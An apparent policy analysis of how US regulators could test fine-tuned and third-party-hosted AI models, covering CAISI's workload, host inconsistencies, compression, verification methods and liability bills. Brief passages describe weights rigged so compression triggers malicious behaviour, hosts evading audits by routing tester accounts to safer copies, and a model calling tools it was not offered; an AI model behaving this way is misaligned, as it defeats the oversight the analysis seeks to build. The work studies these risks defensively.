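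Models are already commonly modified more than once. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found 191,072 recorded links from a model to a fine-tuned version of it. Their counts of longer chains imply that 40,922 of these fine-tunes, about a fifth, were made from a model that was itself a fine-tune, and that 10,965 had been through at least three rounds of fine-tuning. Some model families extend to nearly 40 generations.

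Officials would therefore have to compare each version with its last tested ancestor, not its immediate parent. The Joint Research Centre study uses its distance measure partly for this reason. If three successive companies each raise a model's level in one domain by 0.4, the distances add up to 1.2, the same as the distance from the original. If a later change reverses an earlier one, the sum overstates the true distance, but it never understates it. Officials could keep a running total and order a direct comparison once it passed the cut-off.

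That requires everyone who modifies a model to publish their figure and name the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description is on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it, and that about 30 per cent of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation. They could count only the links that uploaders had recorded, so the true number of fine-tunes is higher.

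### What the testers can handle

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a total of about $15 million that year. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, which implies a British budget of just under $90 million. The Associated Press's figure of eight times CAISI's regular $10 million implies a similar budget of $80 million.

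CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Tom's Hardware dates CAISI's founding, under an earlier name, to 2023. That works out to about 17 evaluations a year counting from the end of 2023, or about 23 counting from its first agreements with developers in August 2024. Twenty a year is a reasonable middle figure, though some evaluations were surely much larger than others.

UK AISI's extra resources seem to help it find more vulnerabilities. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's accounts of Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. The companies chose what to list, so this is weaker evidence than a count of all findings.

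More money would not immediately give CAISI more testers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that people with the necessary skills can easily earn more in the private sector. The center may also lose three senior officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration plans to move them. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

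### The workload under three rules

The following estimate is rough and depends on these assumptions:

- Five large American developers each produce three original models a year.
- Each of them makes 12 releases a year that are either original models or substantial changes. Between April and December 2026, OpenAI released at least GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic offered at least Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, some of them only to selected customers. That is six or seven named versions per company per year, and developers also change models without renaming them.
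- People publish 55,000 fine-tunes a year. This spreads the 191,072 recorded on Hugging Face evenly over the three and a half years to mid-2025, so the present rate is probably higher.
- A test costs $500,000, which is CAISI's $10 million divided by 20 evaluations. The center also does other work with that money, but a full test of a new frontier model probably costs more than the average.
- Every review takes 30 days. The number under review at once is then the yearly number multiplied by 30/365.

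| Rule | Tests a year | Compared with CAISI's present 20 | Under review at once | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models only | 15 | 0.75 times | 1.2 | $7.5 million |
| Original models and substantial changes by large developers | 60 | 3 times | 4.9 | $30 million |
| Every public fine-tune | 55,000 | 2,750 times | 4,500 | $27.5 billion |

CAISI now has roughly the resources to test the original models. Testing large developers' substantial changes as well would cost more than the House bill offers, but only about a third of what Britain spends on AISI, so cost is a weak reason not to require it.

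The 30-day limit would be harder to meet than one would expect from the yearly total. If releases arrived at random and an average of 4.9 were under review at once, there would be more than five under review on 37 per cent of days, and CAISI would need nine teams to keep up on 97 per cent of days. Real releases also tend to bunch, as when Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models at the same time in September. A developer that made a substantial change every month would have a version under review for 360 days of the year, and its customers would always be using a version about a month old.

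Testing every public fine-tune is infeasible. Many are unrelated to frontier models, and the model with the most descendants on Hugging Face, FLUX.1-dev, generates images. But even if only one fine-tune in 100 started from a highly capable model, there would be 550 a year to test, more than 27 times CAISI's current output.

CAISI could avoid some tests because many fine-tunes share a parent model. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent, so the average fine-tune has around 1,250 siblings. A few popular models are the parents in most of these pairs. CAISI could fine-tune each popular original for dangerous tasks and test the result. This would let it estimate the worst-case capabilities of thousands of versions at once, though it would learn little about which requests they refuse.

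### Ways to reduce the load

**Short screening tests.** A computer can run a question set such as DualChem on hundreds of models, but the results are imprecise. If a model gets half of 600 questions right, its score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so testers could miss a 3-point gain from fine-tuning. Screening can also produce many false alarms. Suppose testers screen 500 fine-tunes, five of which are dangerous, and the screen catches four of the five but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. CAISI would have to run about 29 full tests, more than it now runs in a year, to confirm the four dangerous models.

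Short tests work even less well for agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, he gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. Testers would see the mistake only by checking every step.

Private companies could expand testing capacity faster than the government could by hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims now rely entirely on evaluations by developers or vendors they choose, and proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill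 to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation.

Even with a ban on payment by result, a developer could choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Having an accrediting body assign evaluators would largely solve this problem. Outside testers could then check refusals and general behaviour, leaving CAISI to do the cyber and weapons tests that need classified knowledge.

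**Exemptions for small modifiers.** Exempting small companies would remove nearly all of the 55,000 fine-tunes from testing, but it would also exempt the security company's. The rule could instead require a small company to have a test only if it started from a highly capable model and made a listed change. If one in 20 of the 550 fine-tunes of capable models involved training on hacking or weapons, this would add about 28 tests a year, at a cost of $14 million, to the 60 for large developers.

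**Sampling after release.** CAISI could test some public fine-tunes without delaying any of them. A random sample would show how common dangerous versions are, but it would seldom find a particular one. If ten of 55,000 fine-tunes were dangerous, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including any. Testers would do better to focus on versions that many people download, that start from the most capable models, or whose descriptions mention security or biology. Even then, people might copy a dangerous version before testers found it.

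## Whether copies run by other hosts behave like the tested model

Even without retraining a model, a host can give users something different from what CAISI tested. The host may compress the weights to save money, run them on faulty software or leave out the developer's filters. A developer that licenses a closed-weight model to a partner's cloud can set terms for how the partner runs it, but an independent host of an open-weight model makes these choices alone.

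Most published comparisons of hosts measure accuracy, such as how often a model solves a mathematics problem or uses a tool correctly. Far fewer measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

### Closed-weight models on a partner's cloud

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. These cloud platforms differ in who runs the model and in how much Anthropic learns about its use.

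Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it runs the models on Bedrock in accounts that the models' developers cannot enter. AWS uses automated classifiers to detect misuse, may also apply them to models that customers fine-tune on Bedrock, and may share the resulting statistics with the developers. Before Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, prompts and outputs stayed with AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers of those two models must let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days and can have people review them, and that customers cannot opt out.

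AWS also treats OpenAI's models differently depending on whether their weights are public. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping traffic to the closed models for up to 30 days if a classifier flags it, so that automated systems can examine it for abuse. This rule does not apply to the open-weight gpt-oss models.

On Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude itself, either on its own machines or on Microsoft's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that the company's safety systems flag some content for Anthropic to review. Microsoft filters the models it sells directly, except audio models, and separately monitors its Azure OpenAI service for misuse. It also runs some other companies' models as "serverless" services, which customers use without renting a machine. Microsoft does not share prompts sent to these models with their developers, and screens the prompts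 only if its filter is switched on.

In April, Anthropic promised in the documentation for one of its products that no conversation data would reach it from either Google's Vertex AI or Bedrock, as quoted in a Microsoft forum post by Sondre (2026), *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*. Bedrock's terms changed for the newest models two months later, so the promise may no longer hold for those models on Vertex AI either.

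| Service | Who runs the model | Prompts and outputs the original developer receives | What a test of the developer's own service could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock | AWS | All, kept for 30 days | The effect of AWS's own misuse checks |
| Earlier Claude models on Bedrock | AWS | None | The same, and the lack of monitoring by Anthropic |
| Claude on Vertex AI | Google's infrastructure | None, as of April 2026 | Google's settings and misuse checks |
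| Claude on Foundry | Anthropic | All, since Anthropic processes them; it keeps flagged content for review | Differences between Anthropic's machines and Microsoft's |
| Other companies' serverless models on Foundry | Microsoft | None | Whether Microsoft's filter is on |

Monitoring by the developer brings a partner's copy closer to the tested model, but some customers object to it. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude on Foundry because of how the service handles data. Filters also block legitimate work. AWS gives the example of police analysts reviewing threatening messages, whose requests a safety system may not be able to tell apart from malicious ones.

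These outer layers can matter more than the weights. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biological research questions to 18 frontier models and found that Anthropic's service refused far more often than any other company's. Nearly all of its strict refusals carried the same "safety policy" code, so the researchers attribute them to the route users take to reach the model rather than the model itself. If they are right, the same weights could produce far fewer refusals on a cloud without that layer. Comparing one Claude model across all three clouds would show whether this is so, and CAISI could do it with ordinary customer accounts.

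Unofficial resellers pose a separate problem. They claim to offer closed models such as GPT-5, often without the developer's agreement, and customers cannot see which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three of these "shadow" services with the official ones, using two sets of harmful requests as well as science and mathematics questions. At one reseller, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers to the science and mathematics questions that differed measurably from those of the official models. A government agreement with OpenAI or Microsoft would not cover such a service.

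### Faults in a developer's own copies

A developer's own service can also depart from the model it tested. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own software, and the faults affected them unevenly:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. In the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to that model on Anthropic's side. The peak on Bedrock was 0.18 per cent, and on Vertex AI the share stayed below 0.0004 per cent.
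- A wrong setting on one kind of chip occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. It affected only Anthropic's own service.
- A change in how Claude chose its next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. The model then sometimes failed to consider the likeliest word at all. This too spared the partners' clouds.

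Someone who tested Claude on Bedrock during those weeks would therefore have seen a version closer to the intended model than many of Anthropic's direct customers did. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users' complaints prompted the investigation. The company described worse answers but did not mention weaker refusals or report whether the faults had affected safety. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

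### Open-weight models on independent hosts

The best-known audit of independent hosts is now more than two years old. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Not every company offered every model, so there were 31 combinations to test. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, chance would explain less than one of the eleven. Perplexity's copies failed for all four models and Amazon Bedrock's for three, while Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together, which the paper discloses.)

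Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that could change a model's answers. But different answers are not necessarily worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much a version differed from the original and how much its accuracy on programming tasks changed, and they did not test refusals.

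*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Hosts' scores ranged from 36.7 to 93.3 per cent. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored lowest. Artificial Analysis' newer *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* combines tests of tool use, difficult knowledge questions and reasoning over long documents, and gives each host's accuracy as a percentage of a reference copy's.

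| Host | AIME score, 15 August 2025 | AIME score, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy relative to the reference, late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex AI | Not included | 83.3% | 78% |

Ten of the 15 hosts in the 2026 comparison were within 4 per cent of the reference, so most copies were close to what OpenAI had released. But the hosts' positions had changed a good deal since earlier tests. The host Together passed every test in 2024 and tied for the best AIME score in 2025, but had the second-lowest accuracy in 2026. Differences between the tests may explain part of this change, but a host's good result last year is a weak reason to skip testing it this year.

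Checking every copy would add considerably to CAISI's work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found 23 companies offering one family of DeepSeek models in late 2025, more than all the evaluations CAISI completes in a typical year. The hosts also differed in speed and in how much text the model could take in at once. A copy that takes in less text could be useless for a long hacking task that the tested copy could finish.

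#### How software and settings change a model

According to a Microsoft engineer whom Willison quotes, Azure scored low in August 2025 because it used an old version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Users of gpt-oss can ask for low, medium or high reasoning effort, but that version ignored the setting and gave everyone medium effort. A government tester who had used Azure that week would have underestimated what the model could do elsewhere.

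A more serious failure affected Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test in which an engineer sent the model 4,000 requests, many of which called for a tool. The model made 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM. A model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The vLLM software had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so Kimi often continued the text instead of answering it. The software also had two faults in how it recorded earlier tool calls. Correcting the format raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000.

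The remaining fault was closer to a safety problem. The model sometimes tried to use tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not offered in the current request. Moonshot's own service has a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools on offer, but vLLM had no equivalent. An application that carried out such a call without checking it would have let the agent use a tool it was not supposed to have. Testing Moonshot's service would not have revealed this fault, because the Enforcer prevented it there.

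Moonshot has since published checks for companies that run its models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the poor results to wrong settings for how the model picks its next word, and reports that differences between its own service and other hosts are widespread. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, an automated summary of an earlier round of checks, lists scores for similarity to the official service, from 49 per cent at AtlasCloud to 93 per cent at NovitaAI. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has an interest in showing that its own service is the best. However, the vLLM engineer, who does not work for Moonshot, found specific faults that anyone could reproduce.

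Published weights do not include the developer's filters or account monitoring, and these accuracy comparisons would not show whether a host had added its own.

### Whether compression weakens refusals

Compression is the change hosts are most likely to make deliberately, and its effect on safety is harder to predict than its effect on cost. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, compression usually made models somewhat less safe and less reliable at following instructions. But it can make a model refuse more or less often, and storing each weight in 4 bits has in some cases preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness compared with harsher compression. On this evidence, a regulator could not treat every compressed copy as dangerous, or assume that an accurate copy still refuses what the original refused.

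The compression method also matters. Some methods retrain the model slightly to repair damage from compression. This is a form of fine-tuning, so it can weaken the model's refusals. *Q-resafe* (2025) distinguishes compression without retraining from compression with three kinds of training data: ordinary useful examples, ten examples written to encourage obedience, and openly harmful examples. A tester who knows only that a host uses "4-bit weights" cannot tell whether the host retrained the model, or on what data.

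*Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers prepared model weights so that compressing them triggered malicious behaviour. A government test of the full-size model could miss this behaviour, even though many people would run the compressed version. For open-weight models, testers should therefore examine at least one commonly used compressed version alongside the original.

Part of any difference between two copies will be due to chance, because models choose words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on harmful requests, varying the temperature and the random starting point. The same model responded markedly inconsistently to between 6.7 and 12 per cent of the requests. In a test of 300 requests, that is roughly 20 to 36 that one copy might refuse and an identical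 copy might answer. Testers therefore have to repeat each request several times on both copies before attributing a difference to the host. They should use the host's default temperature, since most of its customers will.

Hardware and serving software may also change safety results. The blogger Nils Durner ran security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the table, on two combinations of chip and software. The results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more. This is one person's report, and systematic studies of refusals across commercial hosts are scarce.

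### Checking that a host runs the tested model

A regulator that wanted to rely on the original test would need some assurance that a host was running the same model. There are four main ways to get that assurance.

CAISI could record a fingerprint of the weights when it tests a model, then compare it with the fingerprint of the host's file. A standard function such as SHA-256 produces the fingerprint, a 256-bit number that changes completely if even one weight changes. Nobody can work back from the number to the weights, so a developer could safely publish the fingerprint of a closed model. A compressed copy never matches, but if the host disclosed its exact method, CAISI could compress the tested weights in the same way and compare the results, provided the method always produced an identical file. *Broken on Arrival* mentions research into whether published compressed files can be reproduced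 bit for bit.

**Hardware attestation.** Some chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, using a key built in by the chip's maker. If that software checks the fingerprint of the weights before it starts, the statement covers the model too. It could also cover filters that run in the same software. The regulator has to trust the chip's maker, and each statement covers only the machine that signed it. Attestation would also have missed Anthropic's compiler fault, because the chips were running the software that Anthropic had installed.

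With **proof of computation**, the host supplies mathematical evidence that an answer came from the claimed model. This used to be too slow to be practical. A 2022 method cited by Gao and colleagues took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a very small image model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks only a small sample of requests, and reports that this slows the service by less than 1 per cent and needs no special hardware. However, the host has to cooperate, and a small independent host may see no reason to.

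**Statistical comparison.** The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy, and measures whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. Gao and colleagues did this by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Let S(A, A) be the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, S(B, B) the average between two from the host, and S(A, B) the average between one of each. The distance is

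D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

If the host runs the same model as the trusted copy, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose instead that the trusted copy's answers match each other at 30 per cent of positions, the host's answers match each other at 40 per cent, and answers from the two sides match at only 25 per cent. D is then 0.3 + 0.4 − (2 × 0.25), or 0.2. To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with two batches of answers from the trusted copy.

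The test needs no cooperation from the host and cost Gao and colleagues less than a dollar per audit. In simulations, it caught typical changes, such as compression, about 77 per cent of the time with ten answers per prompt. It also usually detected light fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the prompts. Their check of real hosts was less sensitive, so some of the 20 copies that passed may also have been altered.

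Newer studies have concentrated on hosts that swap the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many requests an auditor must send:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests the host diverts to another model, q is the chance that a diverted answer reveals the swap, and δ is the auditor's accepted risk of missing it. With 10 per cent of requests diverted, a 20 per cent chance of recognising each diverted answer, and a 5 per cent risk of a miss, the auditor needs about 150 requests. If the host diverts only 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 1,500. The auditor needs still more to avoid false accusations, because honest hosts use different temperatures and standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that tests that allowed for this honest variety had no power to detect the diversion of 10 per cent of requests with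 a sample of 200. Its own method looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature.

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The host holds an exact copy of the tested weights | Whether those weights answer users' requests |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded the approved weights and software | Whether users' requests go to that machine; faults in the approved software |
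| Proof of computation | The checked answers came from the claimed model | Requests nobody checked; missing filters |
| Statistical comparison | The auditor found no difference on the chosen prompts | Rare swaps; behaviour on other subjects; whether a difference matters for safety |

A regulator could use a fingerprint or attestation where the host cooperates and statistical comparison where it does not. Whether a host must cooperate depends on its legal duties.

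To check the host's safeguards as well, testers have to send dangerous requests to the live service and compare its refusals with those of the service the government originally tested. They would need to use ordinary customer accounts, because a host that recognised a CAISI account could route requests from it to a better-protected copy.

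## Who answers for a modified or hosted version

A host with no legal duty to show which model it runs can refuse to do so. If legislators want modified versions tested, they have to decide who must submit each version, who pays for the testing, and who is penalized if no one submits it. They could hold the original developer responsible for every later version, hold each modifier responsible for its own change, use hosts as gatekeepers, or let victims recover damages from several companies.

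The following case helps compare these choices. Company A trains a closed-weight model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Company B, the security company from the earlier examples, uses A's service to fine-tune the model on records of past break-ins. Company C, a cloud provider that runs A's models under licence, serves B's version. Company D builds that version into an application that it sells to hospitals to probe their networks for weaknesses.

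### The original developer answers for every version

A is the best equipped of the four. It knows how it trained the model, holds the weights of B's version, employs testers and can pay a large fine. If it had to answer for B's version, it would have good reason to screen B's training data and test the result before C offered it.

A would also have good reason to turn B away. Suppose A earns $20,000 from B's fine-tune and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the fine-tuned model will contribute to a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $100,000, five times the income. A might well stop offering fine-tuning to security companies, including those that defend networks, or offer it only to a few customers large enough to share the risk. Even then, A would know little about D's application, which determines what commands the model can run.

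California came close to this approach in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties, by the model or its "derivatives". Derivatives included unchanged copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software, so A would have had a duty of care for B's version and for the copy inside D's application. A developer's duties would have passed to a modifier only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

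Open-model developers objected that they could not control what strangers did with published weights. The sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, partly accepted this. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but it kept the duty of care for other copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it focused on the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such duty of care for derivatives.

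Some federal proposals still focus mainly on the original model or its developer. A bill before the U.S. Congress (2026) to create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. Under that definition, a developer's model can count as a frontier model because of what others could modify it to do. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

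Making the original developer answer for every modified or hosted version works worst for open-weight models, because it would in effect prohibit publishing them. A law could instead require the developer only to run a worst-case test before publication, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and act on the findings.

### The modifier answers for its change

A company that modifies a model knows why it changed the model and what data it used. If it had to test its own version, it would have a reason to leave out of the training data any dangerous material it didn't need. This arrangement also suits open-weight models, because the duty to test falls on a company that still controls the version being tested.

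B's main weakness is its lack of money. Suppose a $200,000 test would cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. The test prevents $250,000 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if B has only $5 million, that is the most it can lose, and the test saves it only $2,500 on average. B will skip the test unless a regulator or an insurer insists on it.

B also lacks information about the original model, and A can profit from selling fine-tuning while leaving the risk to B. A law could require A to share its test results with B in confidence and to run standard tests on B's version for a fee. B could then test only its change and whatever the change affected, as an independent company does when it fits a new engine to another manufacturer's aeroplane.

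The AI LEAD Act would apply a similar idea to lawsuits. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. People harmed by a defective AI product could sue its developer under federal law. A deployer, roughly a company that puts the product to use, would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the product or by deliberately misusing it contrary to its intended use.

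B would probably be liable for harm caused by training the model on break-ins. D could also be liable if it had removed a step in which a person approves each command. A would remain liable for faults in the original model. Running the original and B's version on the same task would give the best evidence of who was to blame. If the original shuts down a simulated hospital network in one trial out of 1,000 and B's version does so in 30, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. The Act does not require tests before release, but a company that had kept such results would find it easier to defend itself.

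### The host acts as gatekeeper

Many people who publish fine-tunes use pseudonyms and have little money, so a regulator may find the host easier to reach. The host has an address, a contract with each customer and the ability to switch off a model quickly. A law could require it to check that testers have examined a model, know who its customers are, and withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

A host could check each customer's file against a CAISI register of fingerprints before loading the model, so it wouldn't have to test anything itself. If the host were responsible for untested models, it would demand proof of testing from the customer that modified the model, and that customer would seek help from the original developer. However, the host might refuse every model whose status was doubtful, which would leave many harmless fine-tunes without a host. A determined attacker could still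 run a downloaded model privately or use a host abroad.

#### "Deploy" and "operate" in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, deploying a model includes making it available to third parties for use, but not giving it to an outside tester mainly for evaluation. C therefore deploys A's model, and D arguably does too. But the U.S. House of Representatives text places the duty to publish a transparency report on "the frontier developer of such model". A host that has trained no frontier model does not have to publish a report, check whether A has published one, or ask whether anyone has tested the host's copy.

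A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. The penalty is $10,000 a day. A host that trains no frontier models does not have to file, even if it runs one. If C is also a large frontier developer, the ban covers its operation of A's model, but the statement lists only C's names, offices, main owners and contacts, not the models it runs.

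The bill also leaves A dependent on C for information. A must report the theft of its weights, but the bill does not require C to tell A if intruders copy them from C's machines. C may report the theft to the government confidentially, as any member of the public may, but officials do not have to review such reports.

A similar problem arises with A's transparency report, in which A must not knowingly give a false impression of the restrictions on the model. A could be in breach if the report describes a filter and A knows that C runs the model without it, but probably not if A never asked. The bill therefore gives A a reason to avoid checking C's service closely.

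Hosts are more exposed in an emergency. An order against A's model would probably bind C once C knew of the order, because C, as a licensed partner, acts in concert with A. The Commerce Department can also limit an order to one channel of access, so it could suspend C's copy while A's own service kept running. Violating an order can bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

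Only the frontier developer can request a hearing or apply to have the order lifted. C and D could lose a product for up to 45 days under a provisional order, with no administrative way to challenge it themselves. Courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds until the department issued a final one.

The bill would leave states some room to regulate hosts. A state might be able to require a company that only deploys models to check whether testers have examined them. But a cloud company that also trains models is a "developer" under the bill's broad definition, so it could argue that it is exempt from the state's rule. The largest cloud companies all train models, so the rule could end up covering only their smaller competitors.

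#### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies because of what they operate and earn, whether or not they trained the model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It applies to a company that meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at the going price of cloud computing, or a larger system that contains one.
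- It offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop the system, suspend risky accounts and cut off users. It would also have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order measures up to a complete shutdown. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Rep. Ted Lieu's office justifies the bill by pointing to AI systems that take actions, such as executing financial transactions. That is a good reason to include application makers like D.

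In the example, the Act would cover A, C or D if that company earned enough from the technology. It would probably not cover B, which does not run the service. Whether C earns enough may depend on how its revenue is counted. Suppose C's customers pay $700 million a year for A's models, and C passes 80 per cent of that to A. C would exceed the threshold if its gross revenue included everything customers pay, but not if it included only C's $140 million commission. With open weights, ten independent hosts could each earn $100 million from the same model, and the Act would cover none of them.

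The computing threshold also depends on prices. If a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second costs $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. If the hourly price halves, the training cost falls to about $69 million, and a model could drop out of the Act's coverage without changing. The department could correct this when it updates both definitions each year. It would have to consider how developers make their weights available and the burden on small businesses.

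The Act does not require any testing. C would need an off switch, but not proof that anyone had examined B's version. The department could order a shutdown only after an incident, such as unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The department's rules could also provide for returning to an earlier version, which would be safer if testers had examined it.

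Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that Lieu wants the Act passed before this Congress ends and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. It also raises the question of whether the Act would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a structured test of an unreleased model. That question matters more for A than for C, because C's copies are already on sale.

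#### Identifying customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rest on an order from January 2021, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

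The proposed rule applied to services on which customers can run software they choose. It would have covered a foreign company that rented C's machines to fine-tune open weights, but it is unclear whether it would have covered someone who used a finished model through D's application. It did not cover American customers.

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers, including Americans, who bought enough computing to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to assess whether these customers intended to train one, and be able to shut down their computing. The rule covered clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days at full speed. A December 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress used the same speed threshold to define a "covered data center". AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists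 that bill as defunct (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024).

Rules designed to detect very large training runs would miss B's fine-tune, which might need only eight chips for a few days. Checking the people who use a version like B's would be more useful. C or D could, for instance, require a customer to prove that it owns the network it wants to probe.

### Several companies share liability

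Suppose D's application shuts down a group of hospitals and causes $500 million in damage. A court finds B 60 per cent responsible, A 20 per cent, D 15 per cent and C 5 per cent. B can pay only $5 million and D only $10 million.

If each company owes only its own share, A pays $100 million and C pays $25 million, and the hospitals recover $140 million in all. If the companies are jointly liable, the hospitals can collect the full $500 million from A, which then has little hope of recovering B's and D's shares. Joint liability is much better for victims, and it gives A and C a strong reason to insist that B and D test their products and buy insurance. But it also makes A pay for much harm it did not cause, so A may again turn small customers away.

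Sharing liability can also weaken testing before any harm occurs, because each company has part of the relevant knowledge and may expect another to do the testing. B knows the training data and D knows the tools, so neither can test everything alone. A law could avoid this by making one company responsible for testing and requiring the others to supply what it needs.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and uses joint liability. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. B's fine-tune may be within A's control, since A sold the service and ran the training. The directive would help injured patients but not hospitals seeking compensation for lost business. It also excludes free and open-source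 software supplied outside commercial activity.

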